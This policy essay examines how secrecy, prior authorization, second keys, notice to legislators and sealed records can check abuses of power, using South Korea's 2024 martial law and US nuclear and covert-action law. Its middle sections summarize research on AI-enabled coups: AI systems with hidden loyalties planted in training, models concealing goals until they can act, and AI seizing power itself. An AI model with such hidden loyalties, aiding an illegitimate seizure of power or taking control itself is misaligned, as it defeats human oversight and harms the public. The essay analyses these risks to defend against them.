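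The announcement turned a deep secret into a shallow one. People now know that the weaknesses exist and can prepare for them without knowing how to exploit them. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the public heard about them only after a week of conflicting warnings, and describes how the companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm fears.

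Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, saying only that they made them in "recent months". Outsiders therefore cannot work out how long the exposure lasted, or check what anyone who knew about the weaknesses did before the announcement. Replacing the cryptography will protect future messages, but not encrypted messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

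Under the American government's June 2026 order on early access to AI models, officials also learn about models before the public does. The order includes classified benchmarking, which means measuring what models can do without making the details public. This may help officials act sooner against a dangerous model that a company has built. It offers little protection if those officials are themselves considering a secret act, because the public still has to wait for a leak or an announcement.

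Under ordinary regulation, much of companies' internal use of AI stays hidden. Kwon and Casper examined the rules and proposals in force or under discussion in January 2026. California and New York required large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Regulators would not receive the underlying test results and had no independent way to check the summaries. Both laws also required developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defined the word.

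Developers could decide for themselves which changes to a model were large enough to report between summaries, so many small changes could add up to a large one without being reported in that time. If METR's trend continues, the time horizon grows by almost 80 per cent in three months.

In the European Union, a developer had to give regulators a detailed report when it put a powerful general-purpose model on the market. If the model stayed inside the company, regulators would mainly see a general description of its safety procedures. A bill in the United States Congress would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and model weights, but officials would first need to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but only if the model left their control.

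Kwon and Casper do not think these gaps are easy to close. The same use of a model may be both research and everyday work, and a rule that treats every experiment as deployment could burden useful research.

Companies can give outsiders more access than the law requires, as Anthropic did for METR. It shared internal test scores, data on computing power and forecasts, and let METR interview its staff. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving away information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, though they cannot judge it for themselves.

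This kind of access also depends on staff willing to talk to outside evaluators. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disagreed, Chan reports. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job and said the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before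 sharing material. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public lacks the evidence to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have been enforcing a rule that any organization with valuable secrets needs, or it may have punished people for doing the work it had asked of them. Either way, the remaining staff have learned that they can lose their jobs in a dispute over what they share with an outside evaluator. The three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

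In the leak model, this would reduce each insider's yearly chance of speaking, at least among people who want to keep their jobs. The dismissals may have made the researchers themselves more likely to speak, and they did make their dispute with the company public.

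## Acts that disable the people who would correct them

Early exposure is useless if the people who would respond to it can no longer act. After the leaks of 2013, Congress was still free to end the bulk collection of phone records. If the National Security Agency had instead used its intercepts to blackmail the legislators who oversaw it, a newspaper might have exposed the blackmail just as quickly, but those legislators would have been afraid to end it.

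Unlike a merely harmful act, one that closes a parliament, intimidates judges, silences the press or removes officials who would refuse orders also slows the response to it. If it does enough damage, no response ever comes, and it hardly matters how soon the public finds out.

The number of people an act hurts is a poor guide to whether it disables those who would correct it. The bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people but left American voters and courts as free as before. Locking a few dozen legislators in a room overnight might decide who governs a country without injuring anyone.

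In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan, who already controlled South Korea's army, forced the government to extend martial law to the whole country. Soldiers arrested leading politicians and kept members of the National Assembly out of their building when they tried to meet. In Gwangju, soldiers killed well over a hundred people who resisted. The legislators knew what was happening but could not stop it. Chun ruled until 1988, and a court did not convict him until 1996.

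### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol made South Korea's next declaration of martial law on 3 December 2024, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. The opposition majority in the Assembly had proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials during his presidency and was trying to cut his budget. He told television viewers he was defending the country from "North Korean communist forces".

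Under South Korea's constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all the National Assembly's members ask him to, as Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law* explains. Yoon sent soldiers and police to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told commanders to break down the doors and drag the members out. His defence minister wanted to locate fourteen people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025) gives the court's verdict in English.

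The times below come mainly from Newsday and *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024), which differ by a few minutes. The helicopter times come from *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025), by the legal scholar Yoomin Won.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:29 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10:46 p.m. | A colonel refuses to let army helicopters cross Seoul |
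| 11:00 p.m. | Martial law takes effect, and crowds start to gather at the Assembly |
| 11:28 p.m. | The army announces a ban on political activity and controls on the media |
| 11:40 p.m. | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
| About midnight | More than 150 members have arrived, some by climbing over fences |
| 12:38 a.m. | Soldiers break into the main building |
| 12:47 a.m. | The speaker opens the session |
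| 1:02 a.m. | Members vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| About 1:10 a.m. | Soldiers begin to leave |
| 4:30 a.m. | The government lifts martial law |

Exposure was immediate because Yoon announced the act himself. He could hardly have kept it secret, since martial law works only if soldiers, police and citizens know they are supposed to obey it. The Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours later. Soldiers had been inside the building for 24 minutes by then, and the act would have been complete once they could prevent a vote.

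The number of votes also left a small margin. The Assembly has 300 seats, so the motion needed 151 votes. It got 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. If soldiers had kept out forty of the 190 members who voted for it, the motion would have failed.

The colonel in the table, Kim Moon-sang, turned down the helicopters three times because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. Won says this delayed them by 40 minutes. Without the delay, and if everything else had taken as long as it did, soldiers would have entered the building just before midnight. Barely enough members were present for a vote at that point, and their session would not start for most of another hour.

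Soldiers also began to leave more than three hours before Yoon told the country that he accepted the result. If their commanders had waited for him to agree, the vote might have changed nothing that night.

### Officers who stalled

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the legislators out, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. When a commander wanted to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that this would be unlawful. Another army lawyer persuaded her corps not to send troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a phone call from Yoon asking for help with the arrests.

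Many of those involved followed only part of their orders. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to blockade the Assembly but did not carry out the order to arrest its members. Soldiers entered the election commission, took phones from the staff and filmed the computer systems. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

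Kwak Jong-keun, head of the South Korean army's special forces, said he had not passed on the order to drag legislators out because those who carried it out "would naturally be held legally responsible later", according to NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). His remark is weak evidence that the prospect of a trial can restrain officials, because he made it after the attempt to impose martial law had failed, when he had strong reason to distance himself from it. One of his brigade commanders later testified that Kwak had phoned him shortly before 1 a.m. and passed the order on, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*.

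Chun In-bum, a retired special forces general, gave a different explanation, telling NPR that the soldiers were "democratically trained citizen soldiers, not zombies". The soldiers could have had both motives, and nothing that happened that night shows how much each one mattered.

The armed forces had been more willing to obey when they did not know what an order was for. An appeals court found that Yoon had earlier approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction he could use as a pretext for martial law. Drone operators can't refuse to help with a seizure of power if they don't know that one is planned.

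### Removal and trial

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office. When investigators came to detain him in early January, his guards blocked them. On a second attempt, twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside.

The Korean judge Eungi Hong (2025) records in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, 111 days after it received the case. Yoon argued that he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public about an obstructive opposition, and that it had been too short to do any damage. The court agreed that the Assembly should have tried harder to compromise, but said that a president may not use martial law as a warning and that the grounds for removing him had arisen as soon as he imposed it. In June voters elected as president the opposition leader,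 Lee Jae-myung, who had livestreamed himself climbing into the Assembly grounds.

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly and arrest key politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Yoon still says he acted within his authority and was not trying to hold on to power. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to Yoon Min-sik's *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (2026).

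In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for bypassing the Cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest, which made that sentence final. This was the first of the martial law cases to reach that court, according to Kim (2026), *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. In September a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and eighteen years, with Kwak receiving the shortest term, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). In the latest ruling, on 4 December 2026, an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence for the drone flights from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) says the judges thought the lower court had defined the crime of benefiting the enemy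 too broadly.

This is about as thorough as later accountability gets, and it came much faster than in Chun's case. But it all followed from the vote at 1:02 a.m. The army's decree had banned the activities of the Assembly and the political parties, and Yoon's officials had tried to locate retired senior judges for possible arrest. If the vote had failed, the institutions that later tried him might have been unable to.

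### What AI could replace

Yoon failed because he needed the help of people who would not give it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need. Even dictators have depended on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, so these people have had some power to refuse. The paper describes three ways a small group could bypass them.

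The most direct such act is to replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which to obey when the two conflict, and the robots turn out to follow some illegal orders.

An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly favouring whoever had tampered with its training. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, one compromised generation could pass its loyalty on to the next without anyone else knowing. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Hidden loyalty would damage later accountability more than open loyalty, because legislators might approve such a system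 and rely on it themselves.

Finally, a few executives or officials might keep the strongest AI systems to themselves. They would have more help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design than everyone trying to stop them, and would rely on fewer human employees who might object or leak. This risk exists even if neither the army nor the civil service has adopted AI.

Replacing staff with copies of one AI system can make an illegal order much more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of twenty people, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If twenty copies of one AI system do the work instead, each with the same 90 per cent chance of obeying, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all of them obey stays close to 90 per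 cent.

In practice, soldiers do not decide independently, because they watch what other soldiers do, and a seizure of power can survive some refusals. More hopefully, a system that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every unit at once, and might have been firmer than the police chief in Seoul. The danger comes from whom the systems obey, and a leader who wants obedience has a strong interest in how that is decided.

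Forethought says all this requires AI far more capable than the systems available in April 2025, when its paper came out. It also thinks developers and governments can greatly reduce the risk if they prepare in time. It warns that a ruler who no longer needed human supporters could discard even the allies who had helped to seize power.

### Tools for the next government

Power can also become harder to correct in ways less visible than soldiers at a parliament. A government may build an AI system for lawful purposes, then lose an election and hand the system to a successor who abuses it.

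In Peterson's model of how insiders learn what an AI review system will let through, the danger comes from a change of government. A country first sets up safeguards, such as appeals and limits on who can use the system. Its government then adopts AI to save money and turns vague laws into precise tests that each decision must pass, so that it can defend the results. A new government inherits the tests and, if it is hostile to democracy, can use them as a guide to abuses that look lawful.

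In the model, each successor has some probability of being hostile. If that probability is 10 per cent at every change of government, the chance that at least one hostile government will have had the system after five changes is 41 per cent. Even officials who would never abuse the system themselves therefore have to consider who will have it in twenty years.

A later democratic government could in principle take the system apart. Peterson argues that this may be hard even if the pressure to adopt it was only temporary, because the new government also inherits working practices that are hard to undo. Each abuse may also be small and look lawful, so there is no moment like 1:02 a.m., when everyone can see what to reverse and how.

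This argument is theoretical, but there is some evidence about the kind of tools involved. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found that the systems in democracies and autocracies shared the features that enable authoritarian practices, in varying combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly. The shared features included administrative data pooled for use by the police, gaps in regulation and human overseers who did not follow the rules for checking the system.

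The comparison covers only six systems, which the researchers chose partly because enough public information existed about them, so it can't show how common these features are. It also doesn't show that any of the democracies has lost the ability to vote its government out. It does suggest that a hostile successor would find some of these features already in place.

### Who could still resist

One objection to the argument about coups is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so human soldiers will be able to refuse orders for a long time. Forethought also expects armies to be cautious, but thinks competition with a rival could rush them. It adds that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army stayed out of the way. If an army had automated a tenth of its units, soldiers in the other nine-tenths could still refuse to join a coup. But holding back,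 as Colonel Cho did when he helped to save the Assembly by waiting at a bridge, would no longer be enough, because the soldiers would have to fight the automated units to stop them.

Democracies also divide power among many institutions, and anyone trying to seize it would have to deal with all of them. This helped a good deal in Seoul, where the army, the police, the intelligence service and the president's own party each contained people who refused to cooperate. AI would weaken this protection if the institutions all relied on the same system, or on systems with the same hidden loyalty. Much of it would remain if they bought different systems from different companies.

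Courts, legislatures and regional governments can use AI themselves, and as long as their best systems are only months behind the most advanced ones, they should be able to spot a legal trick or a forged document about as well as the executive can. This is a good defence against slower abuses, where the difficulty is noticing a pattern across thousands of cases. It is less helpful against force, since better software would not have got the investigators past Yoon's guards in January 2025.

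A would-be ruler would also have to trust the AI systems involved. Nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable system will do what its developers intend, and Forethought accepts that a system that helped someone take power might later take it for itself. That risk ought to discourage a careful person, but Yoon's example suggests that people who try to take power are not always careful.

The remaining objection is that the public would still resist an open seizure of power. People can strike, refuse to pay taxes and fill the streets. Strikes lose their force only if machines can do the strikers' work, which is a long way off for much physical labour. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1. But until such robots can match people at the work, any new ruler will need people such as electricians and nurses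 to keep working.

Crowds, by contrast, depend on the restraint of whoever faces them. Outside the Assembly, people surrounded an armoured vehicle, and a party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle. The soldier raised it towards her and then backed away. Won writes that troops did not fire at citizens that night. Troops did fire at citizens in Gwangju in 1980, and the protests there did not stop Chun from taking power.

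## Checks that work before the act

On the night Yoon declared martial law, Colonel Kim held up the helicopters by asking what they were for, though no procedure required him to ask. A prior check turns such a question into a requirement that officials must meet before an act can go ahead. Some checks apply months in advance and others only on the day. American law on nuclear weapons and covert operations contains several prior checks but also has some obvious gaps.

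### Authorization for a nuclear first strike

A legislature that must authorize an act beforehand can stop it at the earliest stage. American law does not require the president to get Congress's approval before using nuclear weapons. As the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the process, an aide who stays near the president carries a case that reportedly contains prepared attack plans. The president chooses a plan and proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries. Advisers can argue with him, but neither the generals nor Congress can overrule him. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to a revised order than a refusal.

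This arrangement exists because a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Missiles from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

A president who strikes first is under no such pressure, because he chooses the moment, and this is the main argument for making him ask Congress. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* reports a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Defenders of that authority reply that an enemy is less likely to attack if it knows the president can act at once. Allies without nuclear weapons also want the United States to keep threatening a nuclear response to extreme non-nuclear attacks, and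 that threat may be less convincing if carrying it out requires a vote in Congress.

People also disagree about how much Congress could change the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service treats the president's authority as inherent in his constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which would leave Congress more room to change it.

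The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) is the strictest of the current bills on launch authority. It would forbid spending money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. Read literally, this definition would also stop a president from firing back while enemy missiles were still in the air.

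The House version went to committee in January 2025, according to WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), and was still there in May 2026. Dumbacher thought such bills were unlikely to advance, and they will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The question has become more pressing since the bills were introduced. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) reports a late-October appeal.

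Authorization takes time, and an open vote makes the plan public. Authorization also fails as a check if legislators vote on false information. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from law professor Ashley Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin. In 1964 the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers, and Congress gave President Johnson open-ended permission to use force. Deeks thinks Congress would probably have given him less authority if more of its members had known the truth.

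Secretary of State Marco Rubio told legislators in November 2025 that the United States had no legal authority to invade Venezuela and remove its president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the Senate rejected a bill to block an attack. American forces seized Maduro two months later, and Democrats said the administration had misled them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026).

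### A second key

A second key requires another person to approve the act. It takes less time than a vote and reveals the plan to few people. The United States uses such checks on everyone below the president. Since the 1960s, for example, coded locks called permissive action links have prevented crews from using nuclear weapons without authorization.

The *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, a bill published by the Office of Rep. Scott Peters (2025), would apply the idea to the president. Within the seven days before a first strike, the defence secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders that the president's decision was valid and legal. The bill makes exceptions for a declared war, a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally, and a warning of incoming missiles.

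Requiring a second official's approval also blocks some good decisions. Suppose each of two officials would approve a reckless order one time in five and refuse a sound order one time in twenty.

| Arrangement | Reckless order goes ahead | Sound order blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 20% | 5% |
| Two keys, independent judgement | 4% | About 10% |
| Two keys, second official always agrees | 20% | 5% |

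Under the Peters bill, a president could dismiss a defence secretary who refused to certify, which would weaken the check. Britain's right of consent between 1943 and 1948 was better in this respect, because no president could dismiss the British government. But Britain agreed to the bombing of Japan with little difficulty, so even an independent government may approve whatever its ally wants.

### Telling eight members of Congress

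The American covert action law, which applies when the government tries to influence events abroad and intends to hide its role, relies on notice. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. Outside that exception, a finding cannot approve an action that has already happened. Nor can it authorize a breach of the constitution or of any statute.

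The president must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees of both chambers before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can limit the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. He must give them written reasons for leaving out the others. Within 180 days he must either let the full committees see the finding or give those eight people new reasons for not doing so.

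In the meantime, the other committee members must be told that a restricted finding exists and given a general description of it, so they know roughly what is being kept from them.

The eight cannot veto the action. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* records that Senator Howard Baker insisted on making this clear when Congress created the procedure in 1980. Critics complain that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. The eight can raise objections with the president in person, and some observers think an administration would hesitate to go ahead without their agreement.

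The eight could also urge the committees not to replenish the CIA reserve fund that usually provides the first money for covert actions. Congress tops up the fund every year, so this may restrain an operation that lasts for years, but it cannot stop one that is over in a night.

A president can also avoid giving notice in advance. The law allows him to inform the committees afterwards, "in a timely fashion", if he explains why he waited. The definition of covert action also excludes traditional military activities. PolitiFact points out that the Maduro raid fell outside that definition anyway, because the government never meant to hide its role.

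Administrations have differed in when they give notice. The Obama administration briefed members of the group before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, Scripps News reports, while the Trump administration told Congress about the Maduro raid only once it had begun. Rubio briefed the eight earlier in the week of the February 2026 attack on Iran, then tried to warn them just before the strikes and reached seven, according to Semafor. So an administration can give notice in time even for a surprise attack, at least when it wants to.

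### Delay, stages and expiry dates

A compulsory delay gives people time to object. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the president to send Congress certain reports at least 60 days before carrying out changes to the country's plans for using nuclear weapons. The rule covers only changes to the plans, so it doesn't delay a launch.

Some reformers would delay the launch itself. Under a proposal called "decide under attack", a president who learned of incoming missiles could order retaliation but have the armed forces wait until a set time to carry it out. This would leave time to discover a false alarm, and the United States had several during the Cold War. Dumbacher thinks the armed forces are unlikely to adopt the idea because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies.

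A delay is of little use unless somebody outside the project knows it has begun. If each of 300 insiders has a 0.04 per cent chance per year of speaking out, the chance that at least one does so during a 60-day delay is only about 2 per cent. The delay should therefore begin when legislators receive notice, and they need enough information to use the time.

Acting in stages means doing the reversible part first and stopping for a new decision before the rest. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba left an air strike available for later. The covert action law also requires a form of staging, since the president must notify Congress again before a significant new step. In judging whether a step is significant, he must consider, among other things, whether it risks lives or could seriously damage foreign relations if it leaked. Officials can defeat staging by dividing a large step into small ones that each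 seem too minor to report. Money already spent also creates pressure to continue, as it did in the Manhattan Project.

An expiry date ends a permission unless somebody renews it. A programme's supporters then need a majority to keep it, whereas otherwise its opponents would need one to stop it. The law behind the bulk collection of phone records was due to expire in June 2015, which helped to force Congress to decide that month.

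Expiry dates can become a formality if legislators always extend them, and an executive may ignore them. The Iran war continued past its 60-day limit, and *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) notes that American troops were still dying months after both chambers had voted for withdrawal. An expiry date also cannot stop an irreversible act that officials complete before that date.

### Records sealed for later

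A sealed record requires officials to write down what they decided, their reasons and who objected, then store copies outside their own agency for release on a fixed date. It does not directly stop them from acting. The covert action law includes part of this requirement. It makes the president keep a record of which legislators he told and when, but sets no date for publication.

Deterrence is stronger when the record is certain to be released. The official in the earlier example, who faced an even chance of exposure, held back only if exposure would come within about fifteen years. If exposure is certain, that limit rises to almost twenty-two years, so a record that opens after twenty years would deter him but one that opens after fifty would not.

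Officials can keep the dangerous parts out of a record, as Robert Kennedy did when he handed back Khrushchev's letter, or destroy the record, as the CIA did with its tapes. One technical remedy is to publish a "hash" of the record, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. The string reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if anyone changes a word, the altered record will not match it. A hash can prove tampering, but it cannot recover a lost file or show what officials never wrote down.

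### Deeks on the people who stand in for the public

All these checks rely on a few people with access to secrets, such as government lawyers, senior officials and members of the intelligence committees. Deeks calls them "secrecy surrogates" because they stand in for a public that can't see what is happening. She argues that AI in national security makes their work harder.

A lawyer can ask an official why he thinks a particular man is a terrorist. If an AI system identified the man, the lawyer may be unable to find out which factors it used, or whether the government lawfully obtained its training data. Engineers decide what the system should prioritize, so some of the power to interpret the law moves to people without legal training. Deeks recalls that, even without AI, officials misdescribed the National Security Agency's surveillance tools to the court that supervised them because they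 had misunderstood how the tools worked.

Legislators and senior officials have the same difficulty. Many government officials interviewed by staff of a national commission on AI freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Junior staff and engineers may then set the pace, although they know less about the foreign policy risks.

AI also makes blame harder to assign. Secrecy already hides which agency carried out a drone strike. If an AI system chose the wrong target, the fault might lie with the agency, the contractor or whoever supplied the data. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

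Her argument is convincing about officials who have to examine an unfamiliar system unaided, but AI could also help them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that courts and legislators could use AI to search huge records and test the assumptions behind an agency's decision. Whether AI strengthens or weakens oversight will depend largely on whether overseers get comparable tools and are allowed to use them on classified material.

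### Rules inside the machine

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes laws to give overseers that access. Agencies would have to log their use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a body such as a congressional committee or the surveillance court. Congress's auditors would get more capacity to examine national security systems, and whistleblowers in secret programmes would get better protection when they talk to Congress.

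Other proposals would add checks before an AI system acts. They might require several people to approve autonomous weapons, and limit how much autonomous force one person commands. A defence department directive currently governs such weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

Caputo also proposes rules for ordinary agencies. Each would keep a dossier on an AI system's purpose, tests and versions. An agency would have to go through a new public procedure if an update changed the system enough to amend the rule the system applies. Courts would give more deference to agencies that had properly audited their systems. These ideas suit benefit claims and pollution limits better than secret weapons, because few cases about secret programmes reach a court.

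Law-following AI is a more ambitious idea. Developers would train government systems to obey the law as well as their instructions, so that the systems would refuse illegal orders even after machines had replaced the soldiers. Forethought says supporters of the idea still have to work out which laws should count and how a system should judge whether an act is likely to break them. Yoon's proclamation shows the difficulty. For about two hours, a system in Seoul would have had to decide for itself whether a president's formal declaration of martial law was valid. A narrower rule against helping to stop a parliament from meeting would have been easier to apply.

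Some developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. But the companies can change these rules, and Anthropic's apply only to its general-access models. Training also does not guarantee that a model will follow the rules. Companies may be unable to check how a government uses a model, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

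A dispute in early 2026 tested whether an AI developer can act as a check on how a government uses its model. The American defence department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued.

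The department argued that an elected government, not a private company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. Both arguments have force. A company is more independent of the president than a defence secretary is, but it is unelected.

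Its refusal may also achieve little if the government can turn to another company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time, though it said the agreement contained similar limits. Forethought thinks the dispute has at least brought questions about autonomous weapons and surveillance to the attention of Congress, which has the authority to settle them.

### What the law asks of developers

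Some laws already require developers to tell the authorities about models they use only internally. The table shows the rules as of January 2026, when Kwon and Casper compared them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal use | Published safety framework must cover them | Same | Code of practice covers the whole life of a model |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even if the model is never released |
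| If people are in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | — |
| Registration of developers | None | Every two years | — |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle critical safety risks | No provision | General EU directive due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 |

California also requires large developers to give staff who work on safety an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, and to update them monthly on any investigation. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety may notice a dangerous project but have no protection under this law.

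The EU's AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, though nobody has tested this. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify for the exemption.

These rules mostly produce reports, and an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong. By contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing on people. The AI laws also do little to constrain governments, because the state laws regulate developers and the EU's Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

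### Which decisions can wait

The main objection to prior checks is that a rival may act first while a country stops to consult. Forethought accepts that protecting a democracy is pointless if it doesn't survive foreign competition. Waiting also loses its value when the danger of being beaten is large enough. But sorting decisions by urgency and reversibility shows that this objection applies to far fewer of them than officials tend to suggest.

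| Time available | Reversible act | Irreversible act |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Act, then report at once (disconnecting a hacked network) | Follow rules set in advance (answering a missile attack) |
| Days or longer | Ordinary oversight with an expiry date (a surveillance programme) | Use every check that fits in the time (a nuclear first strike) |

Checks do most of their harm when decisions are urgent (the top row), and this scheme asks for very little beforehand in those cases. In the bottom right-hand corner, a mistake is permanent and there is time to look for it before acting. A race between AI programmes usually belongs in the bottom row too, because a lead measured in months leaves time for a check that takes days. A two-week wait would use up about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead, and only if research stopped in the meantime, but a check on using a capability need not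 interrupt work on improving it.

Officials can exaggerate urgency, so somebody has to test the claim, for example by comparing the time a check would take with the time officials spent preparing. When Senator Chris Coons asked why Congress had received no warning of the Maduro raid, he pointed out that the troops had rehearsed for months. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was 'trigger-based operation'* reports Rubio's answer that the raid depended on several conditions being met at once and that the plan might have leaked. His answer explains why nobody could announce the hour, but not why eight legislators couldn't have discussed the plan during the rehearsals.

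The risk of a leak is real but usually small. Telling eight legislators a secret that 300 people already know raises the yearly chance of exposure by about 0.3 percentage points if the legislators are as discreet as the others, and by about 3 points if they are ten times as talkative. An administration that considers this added risk too high for a plan it has rehearsed for months should have to explain why.

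Urgent, irreversible decisions remain difficult to check. A committee cannot meet while missiles are in the air, but a legislature can decide beforehand who may act, on what evidence and within what limits. American policy already requires a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024.

### A worked case

Suppose a government's AI system finds a flaw in the network a hostile country uses to command its nuclear missiles. Forty people know about it. They expect the other country to replace the software in 90 days. The government could watch the network, plant code that would let it disable the missiles later, or disable them now.

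Disabling the missiles might give the government a decisive strategic advantage, or it might partly fail and provoke a nuclear attack with the remaining missiles. Either result would be irreversible.

In the United States, the covert action law might not apply at all. Since 2018 a statute has counted secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which that law excludes. The defence department must report sensitive cyber operations to Congress, but only within 48 hours afterwards. A stricter system could look like this:

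| Check | How it would apply | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | A public law forbids disabling another country's nuclear command unless Congress approves or an attack has begun | Passed years earlier |
| Second key | An official whom the president cannot dismiss examines the plan and the AI system's logs | Days 1 to 3 |
| Notice | Eight legislators, each with a cleared technical adviser, hear the plan and the objections to it | Day 4 |
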